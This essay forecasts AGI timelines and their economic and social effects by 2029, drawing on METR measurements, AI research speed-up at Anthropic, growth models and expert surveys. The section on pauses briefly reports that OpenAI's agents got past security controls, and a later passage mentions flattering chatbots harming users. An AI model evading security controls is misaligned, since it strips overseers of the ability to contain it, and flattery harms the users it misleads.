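METR's time horizons are the most widely quoted measure of AI progress, but models have repeatedly become too capable for the tests used to measure them. In May 2026, METR said that its set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update's new task set includes much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate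 how long people would need for them.

According to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Taking that as 40 hours in November 2026, the time horizon 36 months later would be

H = 40 × 2^(36/d) hours

where d is the doubling time in months. The table uses METR's new estimate of 3.6 months and the slower average of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

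| Doubling time | Doublings by November 2029 | Time horizon | Full-time work for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 | 41,000 hours | 20 years |
| 7 months | 5.1 | 1,400 hours | 8.5 months |

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, supports a doubling time closer to the faster one. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the horizon would double every 4.3 months. This does not independently confirm the faster doubling time, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested. The index also has no score that corresponds to AGI.

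The capability claim depends on reliability and the kind of task, as well as on task length. On length alone, even the slower trend would be nearly enough, because lawyers, accountants and programmers rarely do a single task that takes more than eight months. But METR's headline figure is the length at which a model succeeds half the time, and employers need accountants to be right far more often than that. METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which is not true of much professional work.

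The models did badly on some tests of judgment in METR's update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they designed no new AI evaluations that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is hard to apply to judgment. It rewards a model for correct answers, but nobody can say for months whether a choice of research direction, for example, was right.

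Naam has the most striking evidence that AI systems do worse at real work than on tests. Google and OpenAI have published data on how well their systems do real tasks inside the companies. The systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Some gap was to be expected, because METR measures how long tasks take programmers with general skills, and someone who already knows the field may be up to ten times faster.

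A constant 33-fold gap would delay AGI by only about five doublings, or 18 months at the faster rate and three years at the slower one. If the same factor applied to the figures in the table, the real-world horizon in November 2029 would be about seven months of work on the faster trend but only about one week on the slower one.

Naam thinks the gap is widening. He found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than you would have predicted from benchmarks. If he is right, neither row of the table is a good guide to professional work, although four months of data from one company can't establish a trend.

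### AI that speeds up AI research

Straight-line extrapolation would underestimate progress if AI systems sped up AI research, because each improvement would bring the next one sooner. Until recently, most of the evidence for this came from AI companies. METR has now published an outside check, based on eleven weeks its staff spent at Anthropic between August and October 2026.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up at the time of the visit.

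Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also noted that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress but had little confidence in that conclusion.

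Outsiders can't check most of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other companies a roadmap.

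Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace would require. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Growth in computing power had not accelerated, so the algorithms must have been improving about two to three times as fast as before.
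2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. After several months of faster progress, keeping up the pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times the original amount.

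Cotra calls the final figure very uncertain. It is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence. Cotra writes that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Several of their simpler methods give similar dates. For example, extending the recent trend in the models' research judgment gives the second half of 2027, and extending the staff's reported productivity gains gives mid-2028.

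A superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily be AGI, because it could design excellent experiments and still be a poor negotiator or tax adviser. An automated coder, an earlier milestone in the project's model, is even further from the strict definition. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as LEAP's definition, except that LEAP also requires a company to sell the system at a reasonable price.

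Their forecast deserves weight because it explicitly models the feedback from AI to AI research, but it has been unstable. Less than three months earlier, the chance of the speed-up they now infer for November 2026 was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They don't yet know why the model was wrong, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made errors.

Earlier models' forecasts have moved just as far when their inputs changed. In 2020, Cotra compared trends in computing power with estimates of the brain's capacity and got a median date of about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that newer data shift the central estimate from such models to around 2030.

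Agreement among people who expect AGI soon is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them are reacting to the same METR assessment. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment changed his view only slightly, but that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Their surprise is a reason to take the result seriously, but this is still one assessment of one company. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

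### Missing abilities and demanding tests

Sceptics can also cite Hassabis, who in April 2026 named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved problems. Today's models don't automatically learn from new experiences, they lose track of information in long tasks, and they still make basic logical mistakes. An employee who never remembered last week's corrections would not reach the 90th percentile of any profession, however well she did on her entrance exam.

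Sarma and colleagues describe an attempt to measure such weaknesses, in which the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and others compared AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. But two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and GPT-5 had severe deficits in long-term memory, which may improve more slowly than the other areas.

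Under the strict definition, a system that fails in even one occupation is not AGI. Suppose a system had a 97% chance of passing the test in each of the 30 occupations. If the results were independent, its chance of passing in all 30 would be only 40%. In practice the results would be correlated, because a system with good judgment in one profession would probably have it in others. Even so, failures in a single occupation could delay AGI under the strict definition for years after most people had started calling systems AGI.

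Some sceptics also distrust AGI forecasts because earlier dates failed or kept receding. But Hassabis and the AI researchers in AI Impacts' surveys now predict earlier dates than they used to. That makes the old failures less relevant, though the new dates could still be wrong, since a whole field can become too optimistic at once.

### Pauses and withheld models

Companies or governments could also slow AI down on purpose. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and announced a broader pause in September, after its agents got past security controls. That month, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

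Short pauses would make little difference to a three-year forecast. If all progress stopped for six months, the faster trend in the table would still reach more than six years of work by November 2029, and the slower one nearly five months. A pause could determine whether AGI arrives by then only if it lasted much longer or began when AGI was already close. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which could last that long, but Trump's opposition makes American participation unlikely for now.

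The strict question covers only systems on sale, so it would also resolve to no if a company built AGI but kept it for its own research or held it back because it was dangerous. METR found that Anthropic's recent gains came partly from unreleased models, which its researchers were already using.

### Two ranges

Four of the routes give a probability for the strict definition, but the AI Futures Project's figure needs adjusting first. The project gives 35% to 65% before 2028, so 65% is a cautious reading of what it implies for November 2029, nearly two years later. Multiplying by 0.75 to allow for a long pause, a withheld model or a failure in one of the 30 occupations gives about 50%. No data support the 0.75, and a reader who thinks a pause is more likely would use a smaller number.

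| Route | AGI by November 2029 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panels, at double speed | 8% | 40% |
| Metaculus, harder question | 31% | 25% |
| AI Futures Project, adjusted | 50% | 25% |
| Company leaders, stretched | 16% | 10% |

The weighted average is 25%. The panels get the most weight because LEAP's experts forecast this exact definition and the surveys cover many people with varied views. Metaculus has a large crowd too, but its target is easier to meet. The AI Futures Project is a small group that relied heavily on one assessment. The leaders get the least weight because they have the most to gain and their figure depends on a rule of thumb. The measured trends have no row, since a time horizon is not a probability, but they affect the average through the correction to the panels and through the project's models.

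Only the panels' figure is corrected for past underestimation, because the AI Futures Project has already accounted for the faster progress and company leaders did not underestimate it. Without the correction, the panels' figure would be about 3% and the average 23%. The choice of weights matters much more. The average falls to 18% if the panels get 60%, Metaculus 20% and the AI Futures Project 10%, and rises to 34% if the project gets 50% and the panels and Metaculus get 20% each. A reasonable range for the strict definition is therefore 15% to 35%. The single best figure is 25%, about twice the 12% starting point suggested by the record of past technology forecasts.

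The loose definition needs less conversion because it is the one Metaculus's easier question uses. That question's July median implies a 67% chance, but GPT-6 Astra's release and METR's November findings came later and are reasons to go higher. A reason to go lower is that somebody has to run a formal Turing test and show that a single system can do all four tasks, and companies may not bother once their customers have stopped caring about such tests. A reasonable range is 55% to 80%, with 70% as the best single estimate, assuming Metaculus doesn't declare the question ambiguous.

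## Weigh the reasons why society may change slowly or fast

If AGI arrives by November 2029, it may have only months, or at most a few years, to affect jobs, output and politics before the deadline. People who expect slow change argue mostly from earlier technologies, which took decades to show up in the economy. Those who expect fast change argue that AGI, unlike any earlier technology, would amount to a new supply of workers. The two groups often have different kinds of AGI in mind.

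### Electric motors and computers

Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electricity did not greatly raise productivity in American factories until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, which saved fuel but not much more.

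The large gains from electricity came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then use cheaper single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But rebuilding meant scrapping factories that still worked, so many owners waited for the old ones to wear out. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until around 1920.

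Computers had a similar delay. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971 and IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, but US output per hour grew by only about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995. It then grew by nearly 3% a year for about a decade, after companies had reorganised ordering, stock control and much else around computers.

Economists cite these two cases because the delays were long, so they may not be typical. Economists also count the delays from early, crude versions of each technology. By the time AGI arrives, companies will have been reorganising around weaker AI since at least 2022, and they already have the computers and internet connections it needs. The delay after AGI could therefore be much shorter than forty years, though history doesn't show how much shorter.

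### The productivity J-curve

Productivity figures can also miss the early benefits of a technology. Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce $20 million of goods a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to $18 million with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 10%. Statisticians would count a new machine as output, but they mostly don't count the valuable new procedures and skills that the ten employees are developing. If the redesign later lets the 100 employees produce $26 million a year, measured productivity jumps.

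The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and rise the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph. They estimated that counting the hidden investment in computer hardware and software would put US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level.

If AGI arrives in 2028, the initial dip in the productivity J-curve could hide its effects in the 2029 figures. But a technology that never raises productivity also starts with a dip. Someone who uses the J-curve to explain weak figures therefore needs direct evidence that companies are reorganising, such as spending on retraining and redesign.

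### Tasks that still need people

Even if every company adopted AGI at once, any work that still needed people would limit how much output could rise. Suppose that building houses takes 50 designers and 50 builders, and that AI takes over all the design work. If no designer can do a builder's job, the number of houses doesn't rise. If ten designers retrain as builders, there are 60 builders and output rises by 20%. If all 50 retrain, output doubles, and better design software can't raise it further.

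More generally, if a share s of all work becomes free and everyone who did it moves to the remaining work, then

largest possible output = 1/(1 − s) × original output

| Share of work that becomes free | Largest possible output |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1.2 times the original |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A doubling spread over 20 years would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, but the same doubling in five years would add about 15. The effect by 2029 therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can change jobs.

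A system could meet LEAP's definition of AGI and still leave a lot of work to people, because it has to do only 90% of the tasks in non-physical occupations. If those occupations made up half of all work, AI could take over 45% of the total, and output could rise to at most 1.8 times its original level.

Agriculture is a real example of the limit. *On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Benjamin Jones on an Illinois farmer who, in 2018, harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. As farming improved, corn became far cheaper, so people spent a smaller share of their income on it, and further improvements did little for the economy as a whole.

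The formula assumes that people can't substitute cheap work for expensive work, which is too pessimistic. With free design, for example, engineers might develop houses that need much less labour on site. The limit rises steeply as AI does more of the work, from 10 times at 90% to 100 times at 99%. If AI could do everything, including physical work, human labour would no longer limit output. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong reason to expect modest growth if AGI can do only office work, but a weak one if it can also control capable robots.

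### Rules, liability and human contact

People will keep some jobs for reasons other than technical ability. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, according to Prospect. Radiologists are still working because their job includes dealing with patients as well as reading images. Hospitals have also found that AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis often fail in real use, and a doctor who relies on such a tool risks a malpractice claim.

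Where mistakes have serious consequences, an impressive demonstration can come many years before a useful product. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, rode in a Waymo car around 2014. By his account, the car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. In October 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-driving was still not close to finished.

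People may also prefer a human teacher, therapist or waiter even when a machine does the job as well. In his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham replies that people have been choosing machines over people for two centuries, replacing the local tailor, furniture-maker and musician with factory goods and recordings. He adds that a preference for human service would protect some people's wages without stopping the output of everything else from growing.

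Cunningham makes a similar reply about regulation. The more productive AI becomes, the more a country or company gains by evading the rules or moving somewhere without them. This argument is persuasive over twenty years but much less so over three, because governments can take longer than that to change a law. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, although its drawbacks are obvious. But many office workers, including most marketers, bookkeepers and programmers, work without a licence, so licensing rules won't protect their jobs.

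### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known case for slow change is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In a World Bank talk of the same name, Narayanan divided the spread of AI into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, individuals start using them, and organisations and laws adapt. Faster research speeds up only the first stage directly.

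In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reaching AGI will have no immediate effect on the world. They expect the economic effects to take decades and the weakest sector to limit long-term growth. In science, for example, they don't think producing new findings is the bottleneck, so making that easier wouldn't transform the economy by itself.

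They have also made a prediction that resembles Altman's. When asked in 2025 what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. However, their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, warns that nobody can say what AI's social effects will be in three to five years. It cites AI companions and the psychological harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users, which surprised most observers. A forecaster who accepts this should be fairly confident of slow economic change, but less confident that society as a whole will change little.

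Kapoor and Narayanan's argument also doesn't rule out sudden harm. As they wrote in May 2026, an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adapt. A serious cyberattack could therefore make AI a major political issue while most offices still worked as before.

One weak point in the theory is its assumption that AI must learn from being used. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reads the essay as claiming that each advance in AI must wait until the previous one is widely used. But an AI system trained intensively on programming might acquire general skills, such as planning, that let it learn other work with little feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research is some evidence that this is happening.

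### Karpathy and 2% growth

Karpathy expects AGI to blend into the economy's current growth rate of roughly 2% a year. He told Patel that he had looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in GDP figures and could not find them. Both technologies spread so gradually that their effects merged into the existing trend, and he expects the same of AI. In call centres, which he considers unusually easy to automate, he expects AI to take about 80% of the work at first, with people handling the rest and each supervising several AI systems.

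In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the economist Matt Clancy points out that US growth has stayed near 2% through electrification, new chemicals and computers. But growth can stay steady even when new technologies have large effects. Without these technologies, growth might have fallen well below 2%. They also transformed daily life, which a growth rate barely measures.

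Patel replied that AGI would differ from these because it would be "labor itself". He compared it to adding billions of skilled people to the world, and noted that Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10% a year for decades when they had plenty of workers and room to catch up. Growth has also sped up before, from perhaps 0.2% a year to 2% with the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, since they replaced people who calculated by hand.

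The main disagreement is about whether AGI will arrive in the form Patel describes. Karpathy said AI would succeed at some things and fail at others, and he didn't expect a "fully general human in a box". Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, objects that this partly denies the premise of AGI. He has a point, because expecting AI to keep failing at important tasks is a reason to think AGI is less likely, but it is little evidence about what would happen if AGI came. Anyone who uses Karpathy's view to lower the probability of AGI, and then uses it again to raise the probability of little change given AGI, has counted it twice.

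Karpathy doesn't expect life to stay much the same either. In the same interview, he said a world with superintelligence would look very strange, and that the most likely outcome was a gradual loss of human understanding and control. GDP could stay on its trend throughout these changes.

### Why AI could spread faster

A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and rebuild the factory to use electricity, but an AI company can give every customer a new model on the day it is finished. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months.

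Narayanan and Kapoor object that this measures access, not use. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. They accept that instant release has probably made adoption slightly faster, but its slow parts, such as changing how people work, had hardly begun after two months. Software also needs data centres, so a shortage of chips could limit how much work AGI does even if everyone has access to it.

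A stronger reason to expect fast change is that AGI might need less reorganisation than a tool does. A company that buys a tool has to decide which tasks it suits, train people to use it and rearrange work around it. A system that can do an entire job could take over an existing position, with the same manager, email account and deadlines. Patel compares such a system to an experienced immigrant, who finds a place in the economy without anyone redesigning it.

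Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements", and expect that companies will need to test one carefully before trusting it. Early electrification is another reason for doubt, because replacing a steam engine with a single electric motor was also a drop-in replacement, and it raised output very little. But a company that replaces an employee saves a salary, which is often far more than a factory saved on coal. AGI could therefore raise unemployment quickly while output grew slowly, because companies would do the same work with fewer people.

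AI could also speed up research outside AI. Research that needs only computers would benefit most. A new drug still has to go through trials in patients, which take years no matter how quickly AI designs the drug.

### When labour can be copied

Economists usually treat the workforce as something that grows slowly, because people take about twenty years to raise and educate. If a company could add a worker by installing another chip, the workforce could grow as fast as chip production. A standard growth model shows how much difference that would make:

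Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent 2/3 reflects the share of income that goes to workers. If labour doubles and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by 2^(2/3), a rise of about 59%.

Cunningham starts with 100 million AGIs, one for each high-end AI chip likely to exist in 2030, and assumes their number doubles every year. For simplicity, he puts them all in the United States and has each do the work of one person. The table adds them to the roughly 170 million people in the American labour force and holds capital and technology constant.

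| Year | AI workers | All workers | Output (before AGI = 1) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 270 million | 1.36 | 36% |
| 1 | 200 million | 370 million | 1.68 | 23% |
| 2 | 400 million | 570 million | 2.24 | 33% |
| 3 | 800 million | 970 million | 3.19 | 43% |

Cunningham estimates growth at about a third a year, which fits the early rows. The formula gives up to 59% a year once AI workers greatly outnumber people. The extra output would also pay for more capital, so he expects GDP soon to double roughly every year, until land, energy or minerals run short. Technology would improve faster too. In a model he takes from the economist Charles Jones, productivity growth is proportional to growth in the number of researchers, so if the number of researchers grew by 100% a year instead of 5%, productivity would grow 20 times as fast.

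The results depend heavily on the assumption that one chip can do the work of one person. If an AGI needed ten chips, the first 10 million would raise output by only about 4%, and the rest of the table's results would come more than three years later. LEAP's definition allows an AGI to cost up to five times as much as a person, and at that price most employers would keep the person. Cunningham's AGI can also do every physical task through a robot, while LEAP's doesn't have to be able to. He answers the bottleneck argument by saying that if some tasks still need people, AGI hasn't arrived, which is true by his definition but not by LEAP's.

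More detailed models also allow for fast growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that adding obstacles to its model, such as workers who are slow to change jobs and investors who are unsure of the returns, slowed growth less than the researchers expected. They conclude that nobody can justify high confidence that explosive growth is impossible. However, a model can include only the obstacles its designers think of, and political resistance is hard to quantify.

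Cunningham mainly criticizes people who expect both AGI soon and modest growth. He notes that several economic models do predict modest growth from AI, but mostly because they assume AI will take over tasks slowly and won't reach AGI for decades. Someone who expects AGI by 2029 rejects that timing, so they can't rely on those models' conclusions. He raises the same objection to economists' forecasts in which even rapid AI progress adds only modestly to growth. A forecaster who expects both has to give another reason for the modest growth, such as a weaker AGI, a shortage of chips or a long delay in adoption.

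Cunningham considers a long delay. He supposes that actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap to potential output each year, a rate at which closing half of a fixed gap would take about 20 years. But he says that because potential output doubles every year, even 3.5% of the gap soon becomes enormous. The next table shows his case and a milder one in which potential output grows by a third each year. Both cases include only AGI's effect, not ordinary growth.

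| Years after AGI | Output if potential doubles each year | Output if potential grows by a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 2.94 | 1.26 |

Cunningham is right that slow adoption doesn't prevent an explosion in his case, since output almost triples in five years, while in the milder case output rises by about a quarter. But in both cases AGI adds only 1% to 4% to output in the first year. So if AGI arrives in late 2028, the third question for November 2029, whether GDP has grown by more than 5%, could still resolve to no even if Cunningham is right about the long run. If AGI arrives in early 2027, a no would be hard to explain unless adoption were much slower or AGI were weaker. The chance of little social change given AGI therefore has to be an average over possible arrival dates.

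### What the Turing test shows

Altman's argument for little change is that computers passed the Turing test and life went on. When he said this in November 2024, no system had passed the standard version of the test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to say which is the person. In March 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provided the first good evidence of a pass.

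"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" reports on 1,023 games of up to five minutes each, played by 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act like a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 was picked 56% of the time. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked 36% of the time and Llama 38%. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as the human 23% of the time.

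Most of the conversations would not have tested whether a machine could do a job. The median game had only eight messages, and judges made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges most often explained their choice by the witness's style of writing, and some correctly picked the person because that witness lacked knowledge that an AI would have had. To pass, a model sometimes has to withhold information that an employer would want it to give. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), an earlier study, also found that judges relied mainly on style and on social and emotional traits.

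Jones and Bergen think the Turing test is economically relevant because it measures whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. That matters for companionship, fraud and some customer service. But a five-minute conversation doesn't measure whether a machine can get the accounts right over months using an employer's records, as an accountant must, or settle who would answer for its mistakes.

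The calm after the Turing test is therefore weak evidence about AGI. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40% chance that AGI would change society little. If that is true, she would have been 99% sure that passing the test would change little too. If AGI would in fact change society a lot, she should still have been about 95% sure, because passing the test doesn't make a machine able to do most jobs. By Bayes' rule, her 40% becomes

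(0.40 × 0.99) / (0.40 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.95) ≈ 41%

The analogy is more useful for the loose definition of AGI, because a system could pass Metaculus's four tests, including its Turing test, without being able to replace many workers. It also supports Altman's narrower claim that people quickly get used to a milestone they once thought remarkable.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The most useful evidence for deciding between slow and fast change is what happens in a workplace once AI can do most of a particular job. Much AI news doesn't help. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, so they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Ordinary GDP growth before AGI arrives isn't much help either, because Cunningham's argument applies only afterwards.

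| What to watch | Favours slow change | Favours fast change |
|---|---|---|
| Call centres | Companies keep people for the harder calls and rehire some they dismissed | Staff numbers fall by more than half within two years and stay down |
| Putting AI to work | Each new use takes months of testing and redesign | AI systems take over existing positions within weeks |
| Use outside programming | Accountants and consultants gain much less than programmers | They gain about as much, and soon after |
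| Licensed work | A professional still has to approve each decision | Regulators and insurers let AI practise alone |
| Research | More papers and drug candidates, but few extra products | More approved drugs and new materials in use |

Call centres are a good early test because the work is digital and repetitive, and both sides expect AI to take over much of it. Karpathy advised waiting a year or two after any job cuts, in case companies reverse them. If call centres still need many people after that, fast change in harder jobs becomes much less likely. If they don't, the case for slow change weakens only slightly, since Karpathy considers most other jobs a lot harder to automate.

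Pay can mislead forecasters while a job is only partly automated. Patel suggested that when AI does 99% of a job, the person who does the last 1% becomes extremely valuable, because the work can't be finished without her. Her pay could rise until AI learns that task too, and then collapse. Rising wages in a partly automated profession are therefore expected if change is slow, but they could also come just before a sudden fall. To tell which is happening, a forecaster has to find out which tasks remain and whether AI is getting better at them.

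## Compare forecasts of social change with what has been measured

Forecasters have quantified the arguments for slow and fast change, and data are now available for two of the five years in Altman's window. Neither the forecasts nor the data test the social claim directly, because no system yet meets the strict definition of AGI. The forecasts show what informed people expect if AI becomes very capable, and the data show how much has changed while AI has improved.

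### What economists expect from rapid AI progress

The most detailed economic forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent eight hours on it, on average. They forecast US economic statistics for 2030 and 2050, first according to their own overall view and then assuming that AI capability reaches one of three levels by the end of 2030:

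- **Slow:** AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory.

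A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents had to judge for themselves how widely people would use the AI. The rapid scenario is close to the strict definition of AGI, but it also includes robots, which makes it more demanding in that respect.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters leaned slightly more towards the slow scenario, giving it 45% and the rapid one 13%. As in LEAP's disputed question, respondents were choosing the best match among the three scenarios.

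The table gives the median economist's forecasts. The growth figures are annual averages for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

| | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

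The economists' overall growth forecast is barely above the recent average of 2.4%, although most official and private forecasters expect only about 2%. In the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% credible interval for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%. The median AI expert expects 5.3% by then. An extra percentage point a year adds up over decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, puts GDP in 2050 at $54.7 trillion with rapid progress, compared with $43.7 trillion on the economists' overall forecast.

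Labour force participation was 62.6% in early 2025, and economists expect it to fall even if AI progresses slowly, largely because the population is ageing. In the scenario where AI progresses rapidly, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline to AI, or about 10 million jobs by 2050.

These 69 economists may not be representative of their profession. The team invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited. The team adjusted for experience and location, but no adjustment can show how the other 97% would have answered.

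### Where the disagreement comes from

Two economists who forecast different growth rates might disagree about how good AI will become, or about what very good AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most disagreement is of the first kind. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts.

| Source of variation | Share of the variance |
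|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about economic effects contributes about 50 times as much as disagreement about AI progress. For participation in 2050, disagreement about economic effects makes up 40% of the total.

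Despite the 0.3% figure, economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. Raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% therefore raises expected growth by about 0.13 points. For someone who thought rapid progress would bring growth of 30% a year, the same increase in probability would add nearly four points. So the result partly follows from the economists' moderate view of what advanced AI would do.

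Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people can imagine different systems under the label "rapid". If one pictures AI that barely meets the description and the other AI that far exceeds it, their disagreement about AI will look like one about economics.

Still, people's economic forecasts don't seem to change much when they become more optimistic about AI. LEAP's panelists, surveyed in February 2026, thought the rapid scenario more likely than Karger's respondents did, but the two groups' economic forecasts hardly differed. A forecaster who raises her probability of AGI should therefore not assume she has learned how much society will change.

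### Would that be surprisingly little change?

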